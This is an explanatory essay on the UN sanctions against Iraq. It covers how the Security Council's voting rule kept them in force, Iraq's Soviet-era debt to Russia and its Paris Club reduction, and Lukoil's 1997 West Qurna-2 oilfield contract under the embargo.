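# Russia's Lukoil contract and Iraq's Soviet-era debt as stakes in lifting the UN sanctions on Iraq

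## The sanctions on Iraq and how the Security Council could end them

From August 1990 to May 2003 the United Nations barred most trade with Iraq. The Security Council, whose decisions bind all UN member states, imposed the ban four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. After a US-led coalition drove them out, the Council kept the ban to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Peter van Walsum, a Dutch ambassador who chaired the Council's Iraq sanctions committee, called the sanctions "the most comprehensive coercive economic measures ever devised by the UN". His phrase appears in the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of an investigation led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve.

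Russia wanted the sanctions eased and had a financial interest in the outcome. Iraq owed Moscow several billion dollars for Soviet arms, and in 1997 Baghdad gave a consortium led by the Russian company Lukoil the right to develop West Qurna-2, part of a large oilfield in southern Iraq. Both were stakes, meaning things of value to a state or its firms whose worth depends on whether sanctions are kept, changed or lifted. Russia was also one of the Security Council's five permanent members (with China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto a substantive decision, but a veto proved to be of little use for ending existing sanctions.

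### Moscow and Baghdad before the sanctions

The Soviet Union began arming Iraq after the 1958 revolution overthrew the pro-British monarchy. In April 1972 the two states signed a fifteen-year treaty of friendship. Two months later Iraq nationalised the Western-owned Iraq Petroleum Company. By then Soviet engineers had helped bring the North Rumaila field into production. Relations were never easy. The ruling Baath party persecuted Iraq's communists, and Moscow halted arms deliveries when Iraq attacked Iran in 1980. It resumed them in 1982, as the war turned against Iraq, and sold much of the equipment on credit. In August 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, joined his American counterpart in condemning the invasion of Kuwait, and the Soviet Union voted for the sanctions. When the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, Russia took over its permanent seat on the Security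 Council and its claims on foreign debtors.

Seven names recur in what followed:

- Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979 until American troops took Baghdad in April 2003.
- Tariq Aziz, his deputy prime minister and for many years the Iraqi government's chief negotiator abroad.
- Yevgeny Primakov, an Arabist and former journalist who had known Saddam since the late 1960s; he was Russia's foreign minister from January 1996 to September 1998, then prime minister until May 1999.
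- Igor Ivanov, who followed Primakov as foreign minister and held the post until 2004.
- Sergey Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN from 1994 to 2004, who cast its votes in the Council.
- Lukoil, an oil company that the Russian government put together from Soviet state enterprises in 1991 and then privatised in stages.
- Vagit Alekperov, a former Soviet deputy oil minister who headed Lukoil from its early years until 2022.

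### What the Council banned, and what it asked of Iraq

The UN Security Council imposed the sanctions on 6 August 1990 in *Resolution 661 (1990)*. It barred all states from importing anything from Iraq and from selling anything to it except medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. States also had to keep funds and other economic resources from reaching the Iraqi government or any commercial, industrial or utility undertaking in the country. The sanctions applied even to contracts signed before the resolution. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Cuba and Yemen abstained. The resolution set no end date for the sanctions, but it created a committee of all fifteen Council members, soon known as the 661 Committee, to oversee them.

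The sanctions were first meant to get Iraq out of Kuwait. After the coalition did that by force, the UN Security Council gave them a second purpose in *Resolution 687 (1991)* of 3 April 1991, which all five permanent members voted for. Paragraphs 8 to 13 required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to give up nuclear weapons and the material for making them, declare what it held within fifteen days, admit inspectors, and submit to monitoring afterwards. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the missile, chemical and biological sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect the nuclear ones. The Council also demanded respect for Kuwait's border and created a fund, financed by a share of Iraq's oil revenue,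 to compensate the victims of the invasion.

Iraq had repudiated its foreign debt after August 1990. In Resolution 687, the Security Council declared the repudiation void and demanded that Iraq "adhere scrupulously" to its obligations to service and repay the debt. But the same resolution kept the ban on Iraqi exports, which deprived Iraq of nearly all the income it could have used to pay. Creditors could not take oil instead of cash either, because no state could import it. Russia therefore held a frozen debt, one that a sanctioned state may not or cannot pay until sanctions end, though the Council had confirmed that Iraq owed it.

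Two paragraphs of Resolution 687 set out how the trade bans might end, and the tests in them differ.

Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days and decide whether to reduce or lift it, considering the Iraqi government's "policies and practices" and whether Iraq had carried out all relevant Council resolutions. This gave the Council almost complete discretion, because a member could cite almost anything Baghdad did.

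Paragraph 22 deals with purchases from Iraq, which in practice meant oil. Here there were two conditions: that the Council approve the arrangements for the compensation fund, and that it agree that Iraq had completed the disarmament steps in paragraphs 8 to 13. On those two conditions the ban would "have no further force or effect". Paragraph 22 makes no mention of policies and practices, or of other resolutions. (The arms embargo stood apart, in paragraph 24, and would last until the Council decided otherwise.)

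By the mid-1990s the permanent members openly disagreed over these words, as Sarah Graham-Brown described in 1995 for MERIP, a research and publishing organisation on the Middle East. Russia, France and China held that Iraq was close to meeting paragraph 22. They could point to its recognition of Kuwait's border in November 1994, which Russian diplomacy had helped to bring about. The United States and Britain opposed lifting the sanctions in stages and insisted that Iraq first comply with all relevant resolutions. They cited its troop movements towards Kuwait in October 1994 as a reason to distrust its intentions. Some members counted Resolution 688, on the Iraqi government's treatment of its own population, among the relevant resolutions. American officials said they did not think Saddam's government could survive if it met the demand to stop repressing Iraqis, so compliance, on their reading,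 was hard to distinguish from regime change.

Russia and France had the stronger argument about oil based on the text. The broad phrase about all relevant resolutions appears in paragraph 21 but not in paragraph 22, and it is hard to see why the Council would have written two tests if it meant one. Their case was weaker on the facts. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, reported from September 1994 that his monitoring system was in place and being tested, but he doubted that Iraq had told the whole truth about its past programmes, especially the biological and chemical ones. Each camp quoted him to support its position.

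### The reverse veto

Winning the argument about the text would not have lifted the ban, because paragraph 22 took effect only "upon Council agreement". That agreement depended on the Council's voting rule, which *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) sets out. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour out of fifteen, and no permanent member may vote against it, though any may abstain. Unless a resolution contains an expiry clause or some other trigger for ending it, undoing it generally takes another resolution, which is subject to the same rule.

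If Russia had put forward a draft declaring that Iraq had disarmed, the United States could have blocked it alone, even if the other fourteen members had voted for it. The sanctions would then have continued without a vote to renew them. The resolution did not specify what form the Council's agreement should take, but the usual alternative to a resolution, a statement by the Council's president, needs every member's consent and would have been no easier to get. The periodic reviews did not change this, because the bans stayed in place if a review ended in disagreement.

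In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron gave the name "reverse veto" to the power of any permanent member to keep open-ended sanctions in force by vetoing the decision to end them. Galbraith cites Iraq as an example, writing that the American reverse veto prevented any lessening of the sanctions after the Gulf War. This is accurate for the oil ban itself, but slightly overstated if it includes the humanitarian exceptions, which the Council widened several times with American consent. The Council did not lift the economic sanctions until 22 May 2003, six weeks after Saddam's government fell.

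The Council could have set a time limit on the Iraq embargo, as it did for certain sanctions on Liberia in March 2001. Those sanctions were limited to one year, and extending them required nine votes and no veto. If Resolution 661 had included such a clause, Russia could have ended the embargo by vetoing its renewal.

A permanent member that wanted the sanctions lifted had three options in the Council. It could veto new measures, such as further penalties on Iraq or an authorisation to use force. It could trade its consent for changes to the wording of a draft resolution. Or it could abstain, which let a resolution pass but showed Iraq and the rest of the world that the Council was divided.

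A speech Lavrov made in 1997, during a crisis over Iraq's treatment of the inspectors, is an example of the second of these. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British public inquiry into the Iraq war, reports that he accepted the need for the Council to adopt "concrete measures" against Iraq, but put on record that the resolution ruled out any use of the Council's authority to justify force. He argued that inspections had found no banned nuclear activity, so that "the nuclear dossier can be deemed to be closed", that the work on missiles was nearly complete, and that Iraq could no longer produce chemical weapons. He said Russia would return to these results once the crisis was over. His list follows the headings of paragraphs 8 to 13 but omits biological weapons, about which UNSCOM had some of its most serious doubts. Getting the Council to close one file after another was the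 closest Russia could get to using paragraph 22, and each closure still needed American and British agreement.

States could also ignore the sanctions. Several of Iraq's neighbours bought its oil outside UN control for years, and Council members, including the United States, knew and did not punish them. Such trade could move oil by truck and pipeline, but it was less useful to a company that needed to invest large sums openly in an oil field under a well-publicised contract.

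### The oil-for-food programme

The embargo hit Iraqi civilians hard, and by 1995 child mortality and hunger had become an argument against it. In 1991 the UN Security Council had offered to let Iraq sell $1.6 billion of oil every six months, but Iraq rejected the offer as too small and an infringement of its sovereignty. The Council made a second offer in Resolution 986, passed on 14 April 1995 by a vote that the UN voting record shows as unanimous. It let states import up to $1 billion of Iraqi oil every 90 days on condition that the money went to civilian needs. Iraq at first refused this offer too, then signed an agreement with the UN in May 1996. The first oil left in December 1996, and the first goods arrived in March 1997.

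The UN controlled the money, and Iraq never received the cash. Each buyer paid the full price of its oil into an escrow account at the New York branch of the French bank BNP, which held the money as a third party until set conditions were met. At first, 53 per cent went on goods for the centre and south of the country, 13 per cent on the Kurdish north, and 30 per cent to the compensation fund. The small remainder covered UN costs, weapons inspections and a few repayments. In December 2000 the Council cut the compensation share to 25 per cent and moved the difference to the centre and south.

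The permitted uses of the money did not include repaying old creditors. In Resolution 986 the Council repeated that Iraq must honour its foreign debt, but it also made the oil immune from seizure while Iraq still owned it and gave the escrow account the legal immunities of the UN. Even a creditor with an undisputed claim therefore could not collect from the billions of dollars that passed through the account in New York.

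The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2007), a briefing on the programme for the US Congress, describes how Iraq chose its own trading partners. Its state oil marketer, SOMO, negotiated sales with companies of its choosing, and UN oil experts checked the contracts and the price. Iraq also bought imports directly from suppliers it picked, within a spending plan that the UN Secretary-General had approved. The 661 Committee then reviewed the import contracts but could not award them. It worked by consensus, so any of its fifteen members could put a contract on "hold", and the United States often did so for civilian goods that might have military uses. Over the life of the programme, Baghdad sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought from several thousand more, and it could favour firms from countries whose governments it wanted to please. It could also grant an oil allocation,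 a right to buy that the holder could resell at a profit, to a person with no refinery or tankers.

The programme grew well beyond the temporary measure the Council had called it. In February 1998 the Council raised the ceiling on sales to $5.256 billion per half-year, although Iraq earned only about $3 billion in the next phase because oil was below $10 a barrel. From June 1998 the Council let Iraq import parts for its worn-out oil industry, and in December 1999 it abolished the ceiling. These changes gave Baghdad more business to hand out.

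Unlike the embargo, the programme also lapsed unless the Council voted to continue it. Resolution 986 ran for 180 days at a time, and the Council renewed it through thirteen phases. If a renewal failed, Resolution 661 would apply again in full. Russia could therefore use its veto as effectively as the United States could, since any permanent member could refuse to renew the programme or, more usefully, refuse to renew it on terms it disliked. Ending the programme would have hurt Russia's own interests, because Iraq would have lost its legal oil income and Russian traders their contracts. But the United States and Britain had reason to fear a lapse too, because the programme was their answer to the charge that sanctions starved Iraqis, and American firms were taking between a third and a half of the oil, mostly through middlemen. When members could not agree on a change, the easiest course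 was to extend the old terms for another few months. In 2001 the United States and Britain proposed "smart sanctions", which would free most civilian trade while tightening control of military goods and smuggled oil. This time they were the ones who needed a new Council decision, and Russia could block it.

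## Iraq's Soviet-era debt to Russia

Most of what Iraq owed Russia dated from its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Iraq entered the war with almost no foreign debt and about $35 billion in reserves. It spent an estimated $54.7 billion on arms between 1980 and 1989 and used up its reserves early in the war, according to *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to the report of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion. Iraq's income also collapsed as oil exports fell by 75 per cent, according to *Tracing Iraqi Sovereign Debt Through Defaults and Restructuring* (Hinrichsen, 2019), after bombs wrecked the export terminals and Syria, which sided with Iran, closed its pipeline to Iraqi crude. By the end of 1988 Iraq owed foreign creditors $86 billion, or 278 per cent of its annual output.

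Country Studies, a series of handbooks written for the US government, puts Soviet arms deliveries to Iraq between 1980 and 1987 at more than $8 billion. Deliveries in early 1987 included a squadron of 24 MiG-29s, then the Soviet Union's most advanced fighter.

Iraq bought only part of this on credit. The Moscow Times' October 1994 article *Russia Seeks to Salvage Iraq Deals* describes Saddam as one of Moscow's best customers, who paid promptly in oil while other Soviet clients sent sugar, bananas or nothing. Hinrichsen, however, reports that from the mid-1980s Iraq delayed some payments for goods by as much as forty months and rescheduled various loans, though it kept servicing most of its wartime credit until the end of the decade. Both accounts can be true if Iraq paid for some shipments in oil and bought the rest on credit.

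Iraq stopped all payments to its foreign creditors after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 (PBS 2004). At first this was partly Baghdad's choice, since it had repudiated the debts, but the embargo then took away its means of paying.

Russia acquired its claim on Iraq through agreements it signed with other former Soviet republics between March 1992 and March 1993. It took on all the Soviet Union's foreign debts, about $97 billion, and in exchange received the Soviet Union's financial claims, which had a face value of about $150 billion. Storchak, in *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club*, written when he was Russia's deputy finance minister, explains that the claims were worth far less because many of the debtors were very poor, most of the credits were in roubles, and many let the borrower repay in goods of doubtful quality. In 1992 Russia was due about $10 billion and received $120 million.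 Iraq looked promising by comparison, because its debt was in dollars and it had oil.

### How much Iraq owed

Published figures for the debt range from $3.45 billion to $12.9 billion and come from very different kinds of source. The Washington Institute's *Oil, Business, and the Future of Iraqi Sanctions* (1997) was compiled from newspapers and oil journals. Reuters' *Putin says Russia may forgive Soviet-era Iraq debt* (2003) gave the sum that Washington was asking Moscow to forgive two days after Baghdad fell. *Iraq's Debt Relief* (Weiss, 2008), a briefing for the US Congress, reproduced a July 2003 list of claims from the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates joint debt relief. *Russia writes off $12bn Iraq debt* (2008), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, gave the total that Russia's finance minister, Alexei Kudrin, announced when Russia cancelled most of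 the debt.

| Amount | Date | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 31 December 1990 | External debt; interest not mentioned | Washington Institute |
| $7 billion | October 1994 | Debt outstanding; interest not mentioned | The Moscow Times |
| About $8 billion | April 2003 | Soviet-era debt; interest not mentioned | Reuters |
| $3.45 billion | July 2003 | Russia's claim in the Paris Club list, without interest | Weiss |
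| $12.9 billion | February 2008 | Everything Iraq owed Russia, mostly from the Soviet period | Dawn |

Interest can explain a good part of the rise after 1990. A debt of $5 billion at the end of 1990, growing at 5.7 per cent a year, would reach $12.9 billion in February 2008. The same rate gives about $6.2 billion in October 1994 and $9.9 billion in April 2003, which only roughly match the debt figures for those dates. New lending cannot explain much of the rise, because the sanctions prohibited it.

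There is also some reason to think that $5 billion was too low from the start. An April 2003 news report, republished by the campaign group Probe International (2003), put Iraq's debt to Paris Club members at an estimated $26 billion without interest, including more than $8 billion to Russia. Three months later the Club's list came to $20.9 billion, of which $17.5 billion was owed to creditors other than Russia. Subtracting that $17.5 billion from the earlier $26 billion leaves $8.5 billion for Russia, all of it principal. This is an inference from a rounded estimate, but it agrees with the report's figure of more than $8 billion. Almost all of the drop in the Club's total between April and July can therefore be attributed to the Russian claim.

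### What joining the Paris Club did to the claim

Russia had to reduce its claims on debtor countries to become a full member of the Paris Club, which it joined on 17 September 1997. USINFO's *Russia to Join Paris Club of Creditor Nations*, a fact sheet from that June's summit in Denver, gives the reasons. Soviet-era claims were hard to value, other creditors had already granted relief that Russia had not, some debtors were very poor, and in some countries the Soviet Union had been the main military creditor. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that the cuts would range from 25 to 75 per cent. According to Storchak, the final rates were 35, 65, 70 and 80 per cent for four groups of countries, with the deepest cut for those that had run up their debts while Moscow was their only arms supplier. Ethiopia's debt, for instance, fell from $5.9 billion to $1.2 billion before the Club's ordinary relief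 began.

Storchak confirms that Iraq's debt was subject to these conditions but does not give the rate, which was very probably 65 per cent. Iraq had also bought arms from France and others, so the top rate for a Soviet monopoly should not have applied. Dawn's *Russia to write off 65pc of debt* reported that Iraqi officials visiting Moscow in December 2003 spoke of a 65 per cent write-off that would leave $3.5 billion. The 2008 figures also fit this rate. A 65 per cent cut reduces $12.9 billion to $4.5 billion, and the further 80 per cent cut that the Club granted Iraq in 2004 reduces that to $900 million, the sum Kudrin said was left.

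Two press explanations of the gap fit less well. Dawn took the 65 per cent to be interest that Russia had agreed to forgo. But the Club had listed Russia's claim at $3.45 billion in July, five months before the meeting in Moscow, so the promise that the Iraqi visitors called generous was largely a reduction Russia had accepted in 1997. *Putin condemns US-led invasion* (2003), in the Middle East business magazine MEED, divided the debt into $3.5 billion from the Soviet era and $4 billion from after it. Russia did deliver some goods to Iraq on credit under the sanctions. In 1994 the UN sanctions committee let it supply tractors and harvesters against future oil sales. But such deliveries seem unlikely to have totalled $4 billion.

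The 65 per cent explanation also leaves a discrepancy, because a claim of $3.45 billion after the cut implies $9.9 billion before it, more than the $8.5 billion of principal inferred above. The starting figure may have included some overdue interest, despite the heading on the Club's list.

According to the fact sheet, Russia still had to apply the cut in negotiations with each debtor, and it held none with Iraq while the sanctions lasted. That would explain why politicians and newspapers still put the debt at $8 billion in 2003.

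Russia accepted a second condition that bears directly on sanctioned states, agreeing not to collect "pariah debt" while the Club was not doing so. The fact sheet neither defines the term nor names any country, but few debtors fitted it better than Iraq. If Iraq was covered, Russia could no longer negotiate full repayment privately with Baghdad without breaking its word to the other creditors. It would have had to wait for a joint settlement and enter it with about 35 per cent of its claim, or roughly $3 billion of the $8.5 billion principal, before any further relief. An estimate of Russia's financial interest after September 1997 should start nearer to $3 billion than to the $8 billion in the headlines.

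### Why payment had to wait for the sanctions to end

UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to honor its foreign debts but gave Russia no way to collect. Paragraph 16 left debts from before 2 August 1990 to "the normal mechanisms", which kept them out of the compensation fund, so the creditors holding them had only Iraq's obligation to pay. The fund took its share directly from Iraq's oil revenue and, by Hinrichsen's count, had paid out $48 billion by July 2019.

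The Council seems to have expected normal debt payments to resume soon. In paragraph 19, it told the Secretary-General to allow for "external debt service" in working out how much Iraq could afford to pay into the fund. But the embargo blocked payment in cash or oil, and old creditors could not draw on the escrow account.

Lifting the oil ban under paragraph 22 would have removed most of these obstacles, because the ban on related financial transactions would have lapsed with it. Iraq could then have repaid Russia in oil or with the proceeds of oil sold for its own account. Lesser changes, such as raising the limit on oil-for-food sales or speeding up civilian imports, could have helped Russian exporters and oil traders but would have freed nothing to repay the debt.

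Creditors had a stronger legal claim to the principal than to the interest. Weiss points out that Iraq could refuse to pay interest for the years when the sanctions made it illegal for banks to process its transactions. Interest raised Iraq's debt to all Paris Club creditors from $20.9 billion to $37.15 billion.

### What Iraq promised

In September 1994 Russia and Iraq signed an economic agreement that would take effect when the sanctions ended. The Moscow Times valued it at $17 billion in October and at $10 billion in November, which suggests that its contents were not firm. Russia hoped the agreement would help it recover at least part of the debt. Alexander Galanian, Russia's trade representative in Baghdad, said in The Moscow Times' *Iraqi Border Move Sparks Trade Hopes*, "Of course we would like to get our debt from here." For that purpose, he added, "we have to do something", and he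 then spoke of lifting the sanctions.

Iraq's clearest promise to repay the debt dates from February 1996. Jamestown Foundation's *Official Reconfirms $10 Billion in Iraqi-Russian Deals* quotes an unnamed Russian official as saying that Iraq had reaffirmed its readiness to repay $7 billion as soon as sanctions were lifted. Under a preliminary agreement, Iraq would pay in hard currency and oil. Jamestown doesn't mention instalments or payment dates.

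Iraq could not literally have kept this promise. *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)* estimates the country's entire output in 1996 at about $10.6 billion in 2003 prices, so the debt to Russia alone equalled two-thirds of a year's production. Oil exports would have recovered once the embargo ended, but the compensation fund had a prior claim on the revenue and dozens of other creditors were waiting. Realistically, Iraq could promise only a stream of oil over many years.

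It is uncertain whether Iraq meant to pay even that. Storchak lists it among a dozen former Soviet allies that were "practically asking for 100% debt forgiveness" on political grounds. He is describing the group and may not have had Baghdad's 1996 position in mind. Still, his account comes from the ministry that was trying to collect, and it is hard to reconcile with Iraq being eager to settle at once. After the war with Iran, Iraq had also resisted Western attempts to reschedule its debts through the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, because it thought it could get better terms by negotiating with one country at a time. The promise to Moscow followed that pattern, and Iraq did not have to pay anything on it while the sanctions lasted.

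### What delay cost Russia

A simple calculation shows how much the timing might have mattered. A payment of *P* dollars in *t* years, at a yearly discount rate *r*, is worth *P* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today. Suppose Iraq owes $8 billion and the rate is 10 per cent:

- If Iraq pays after two years, the debt is worth 8 / 1.1², or $6.6 billion today.
- If it pays after seven years, the debt is worth 8 / 1.1⁷, or $4.1 billion.

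On these assumptions, ending the sanctions five years sooner is worth $2.5 billion to Russia. With the Paris Club's 65 per cent cut, the gain falls to about $0.9 billion.

The calculation assumes that the debt earns no interest. If it earns the same 10 per cent used to discount it, the $8 billion grows in seven years to $15.6 billion, a sum with a present value of $8 billion. Delay then costs nothing on paper, and a patient creditor that was sure of repayment could let the sanctions continue.

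Russia was short of cash throughout the 1990s, so no contractual rate of interest would have compensated its government for receiving a dollar later rather than in 1996. Waiting also increased the risk that Iraq would never pay. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that Iraq comes under a government that refuses to pay, the $8 billion debt, even with full interest, is worth $7.2 billion if payment comes after two years and $5.6 billion if it comes after seven. A creditor in this position gains from an early lifting of sanctions mainly because it is paid before such a government can take power.

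The real value of the debt may have been much lower than any of these sums. When the United States cancelled its own $4.1 billion claim on Iraq in 2004, the US Treasury put the claim's fair market value at $360 million, according to Weiss. At that rate, less than nine cents on the dollar, Russia's $8 billion would have been worth about $700 million. The American valuation came after the invasion, when large write-offs were expected, so it does not show what a Russian official would have believed the debt was worth in 1996. But even in 1996 nobody could have sold the claim for close to its face value.

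### How a creditor's interest differs from an investor's

Russia, as Iraq's creditor, and Lukoil, which hoped to invest there through its oil contract, both stood to gain from an end to the sanctions. A creditor has already parted with its money and needs a debtor that can pay and acknowledges the debt, regardless of who pumps the oil. If American companies had rebuilt Iraq's fields, Russia's chances of repayment would have improved, but Lukoil would have faced competition. An investor still has most of its spending ahead of it and needs access to a particular field on terms that hold for decades. Its profit can grow with the price of oil, while a creditor can get at most the principal and interest.

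Continued sanctions hurt a creditor by keeping the debtor poor. A change of regime adds a different risk, that new rulers who are able to pay may choose not to. Russia knew this from experience, since many of the Soviet Union's debtors, Storchak writes, were unwilling to deal with debts from a previous political regime.

A government that wanted to disown Saddam's debts could also invoke the doctrine of odious debt, which holds that a people does not have to repay loans that a ruler took out without their consent and without benefit to them. Credit that a dictator used to buy weapons for a war he had started is close to a textbook case. Hinrichsen found that the White House discussed the idea at a high level after the invasion. Iraq's own legal advisers opposed it because the doctrine had never become settled law. They also expected most Paris Club members to walk away from the talks, since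 many had themselves sold goods and arms to despots on credit.

Iraq's new government negotiated the debt down but did not repudiate it, so regime change left Russia with a smaller payment from a debtor that still accepted the claim. This outcome was not obvious before the change of regime, or even just after it. The Moscow Times' *Iraqi debt debate* (2003) reports that in June 2003 Gennady Seleznyov, the speaker of the lower house of Russia's parliament, insisted that Russia would not cancel the debt, but regretted that the legitimate Iraqi government with which to discuss it "does not exist any more".

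Russia was the last Paris Club member to settle its terms with Iraq because it demanded that Baghdad honour Saddam-era oil and gas deals, above all Lukoil's. "We are trying to explain to them that debt is different from oil," the governor of Iraq's central bank, Sinan al-Shabibi, said in GlobalCapital's *Iraq edges closer to Arab, Russian debt deals*. He was right in law, but for Moscow the debt had become something it could give up in return for an oilfield.

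## The 1997 West Qurna-2 contract

In Baghdad on 21 March 1997, Iraq awarded a Lukoil-led consortium West Qurna-2, the oilfield that Moscow wanted in return for debt relief. The companies agreed to pay for developing the field in exchange for part of its oil. While the sanctions lasted, they could take no oil and do very little work on the field.

### From Soviet loans to a share of the oil

In 1969 the Soviet Union agreed to help Iraq develop North Rumaila, the field next to West Qurna. *Soviet Stake In Iraqi Oil Industry*, a newspaper report of the time, put the Soviet loans at 60 million roubles at 2.5 per cent interest, which Iraq would repay by selling crude oil to Moscow at market prices. The agreement gave Moscow no claim to a share of the field's output.

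State firms had dominated Iraq's oil industry until the Gulf War. Afterwards the government needed foreign money and offered foreigners much more than before. Iraq wanted to raise its production capacity from a pre-war 3.5 million barrels a day to 6 million in 2010, according to Knott's 1997 Oil & Gas Journal article, *Iraq building E&D project list for post-U.N. sanctions period*. The oil ministry estimated that restoring and expanding production would cost $25 billion in the five to eight years after the sanctions ended.

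Russia and Iraq signed an intergovernmental agreement on oilfield projects in April 1995, and Iraq's parliament ratified it on 6 November, according to *Iraqi Parliament Ratifies Oil Deal With Russia* (1995) in the trade newsletter Middle East Economic Survey (MEES). The agreement had a long-term protocol for projects that would wait until the sanctions ended and a short-term one for work in the near future. In June 1995 the two governments also signed heads of agreement, an outline for later contracts, for West Qurna and North Rumaila. MEES's *Iraq Signs Heads Of Agreement With Russia For Development Of 1Mn B/D* (1995) put the two fields' combined capacity at about a million barrels a day.

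Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Lukoil Expands Stake in Iraq* (1995) relayed a Russian news agency's report that Lukoil would control 70 per cent of Iraq's oil exports after the sanctions. This was hard to believe, because the entire output of both fields would have been less than a third of Iraq's pre-war capacity.

The unnamed Russian official who spoke about the debt in February 1996 valued Russia's deals with Iraq at about $10 billion, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Most were in oil and other energy, but the total also included power stations and a steel plant with a capacity of 2 million tons a year. The week before, Russia's energy ministry had dismissed Iraqi reports of what the deals were worth. The $10 billion is best read as the total value of a list of projects, few of which were under contract.

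West Qurna-2 advanced further than the other projects. In November 1997, two Russian companies were still trying to "reach a final formula" for one oil-bearing layer at North Rumaila, which would have brought the field's output to about 500,000 barrels a day, the Washington Institute found. Baghdad had promised the Majnoon and Nahr Umr fields to the French companies Elf and Total, but they chose not to sign until the sanctions ended, so they took on no obligations that the UN ban would prevent them from meeting.

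### How a production-sharing agreement works

Under a production-sharing agreement, an oil company pays for the wells and pipelines needed to develop a field, recovers its costs from the oil and splits the rest with the state, which keeps ownership of the field. The company risks its own capital because it is repaid only from whatever oil the field produces.

Suppose a field yields $100 million of oil in a year, and the contract allows up to 40 per cent of output to go towards the company's costs. A company with large unrecovered costs takes $40 million of oil, called "cost oil", and carries the rest of its costs into the next year. The remaining $60 million is "profit oil". If the company's share of that is 10 per cent, it earns $6 million and the state gets $54 million. Once the company has recovered its development costs, nearly all the oil becomes profit oil and both sides earn more.

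The result depends heavily on the two percentages. MEES, as quoted by Knott, understood that the West Qurna-2 contract followed the usual pattern, with the companies bearing all appraisal and development costs, but no details of the split had been made public. Any figure for Lukoil's expected profit is therefore an estimate.

### Partners, output and reserves

Lukoil was to hold 52.5 per cent of the contract. Zarubezhneft, a Russian state company that worked on oilfields abroad, and Mashinoimport, a Russian machinery trader, would each have 11.25 per cent, and an Iraqi state company 25 per cent. Al Bawaba's *Lukoil* (2002) rounds Lukoil's share to 52 per cent and names the fourth partner as "Iran's SCOP", but SCOP, the State Company for Oil Projects, is Iraqi.

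Watkins (2003), in *Disputes flare anew over Iraqi E&D contracts*, puts Lukoil's share at 68.5 per cent and its two Russian partners' shares at 3.25 per cent each. The Russian total is again 75 per cent, so the two smaller companies may have passed most of their interest to Lukoil after 1997.

The contract had a 23-year term and a planned output of 600,000 barrels a day. Iraq's parliament approved it unanimously in April 1997, and the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest authority, gave its approval on 6 May, according to MEES's *Iraq Ratifies Oil Agreement With Russia And Holds Gas Talks With Turkey* (1997).

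Estimates of the oil vary, partly because some cover the whole West Qurna field and others only the part under contract. Knott put the whole field at 19 billion barrels and the contract area at 7 to 8 billion. Dawn's *Iraq ends oil deal with Russian company* gave an estimated 20 billion barrels for the site, close to Knott's figure for the whole field. Later estimates for West Qurna-2 alone are higher than Knott's. The US Energy Department estimated about 12.9 billion barrels, according to The Moscow Times' *LUKoil Snaps Up Coveted Iraqi Field*, and Lukoil now gives around 14 billion.

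The companies could not have pumped all of this oil under the 1997 contract. At 600,000 barrels a day for 23 years, the field would have yielded about 5 billion barrels. Reserves beyond that mattered only if Iraq later agreed to a faster rate or a longer term.

### The clauses on sanctions

Development of the field would begin immediately after the UN lifted the sanctions, according to Al Bawaba. Until then, the companies would do only preparatory work that the sanctions allowed, such as engineering and geological surveys and cost estimates. If these had been their only duties, Lukoil could have waited for the Security Council without breaking its contract.

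The Washington Institute reported that the Russian side had to spend $200 million while the sanctions were still in place and lend Iraq $100 million to buy equipment. The $200 million is well attested. Jamestown Foundation's *Baghdad Threatens Moscow Over Oil Development Deal* mentioned it in June 1999. In Energy Intelligence's *It's Final* (2003), Iraq's acting oil minister, Samir al-Najm, described it as a contractual duty and said Lukoil should have spent the money over the previous three years, while the Washington Institute tied it to the duration of the sanctions. The loan is less certain because it appears only in the Washington Institute's compilation.

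A loan to Iraq would have broken the embargo's ban on funds outright. Whether the $200 million broke the embargo is less clear. Lukoil could lawfully have paid engineers in Moscow to draw up plans, and design work for a project of $3.5 billion or more might have used part of the money. It could not lawfully have paid Iraqi contractors, and it would have needed the 661 Committee's approval to ship drilling equipment to Iraq.

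Russia's government was unsure at first how far the companies could go. Pyotr Rodionov, the energy minister, said at the signing that work would start "regardless of the lifting of economic sanctions". He resigned two weeks later. On 25 March a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Posuvalyuk, said much the same, then corrected himself, saying that the projects would start when the sanctions were lifted and that preliminary work would cover the financing scheme, a list of suppliers and preparations for deliveries. According to Knott, Posuvalyuk ruled out any delivery of equipment or transfer of funds.

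This limit was hard to reconcile with the contract. If no funds could go to Iraq, Lukoil could not make the loan, and it could meet the spending requirement only with work done elsewhere. Spending the money in Iraq would break the UN ban and defy Lukoil's own government, but waiting gave Baghdad a reason to declare the contract broken, as it did when it cancelled the deal in December 2002.

Lukoil could either find work that the sanctions did not clearly prohibit or seek permission to proceed. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia to Move Forward on Iraqi Oil Deal?* cites a Western diplomat who thought a "gray area" might allow some investment at once. In June 1999 Lukoil reportedly asked the Russian Foreign Ministry to have the Security Council discuss allowing some oilfield work, while a company official said Lukoil would not start work in violation of the sanctions.

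ICC's *Key role for LCs in Iraqi oil4food programme* describes an $8 million contract for the Russian companies Zarubezhneft and Tatneft to drill 45 wells in northern Iraq. The UN apparently approved it in December 2000 over British objections. The drillers would be paid from Iraq's escrow account in New York, like any other supplier, but Lukoil needed to bring its own money into Iraq and take oil out, and the oil-for-food programme had no procedure for that.

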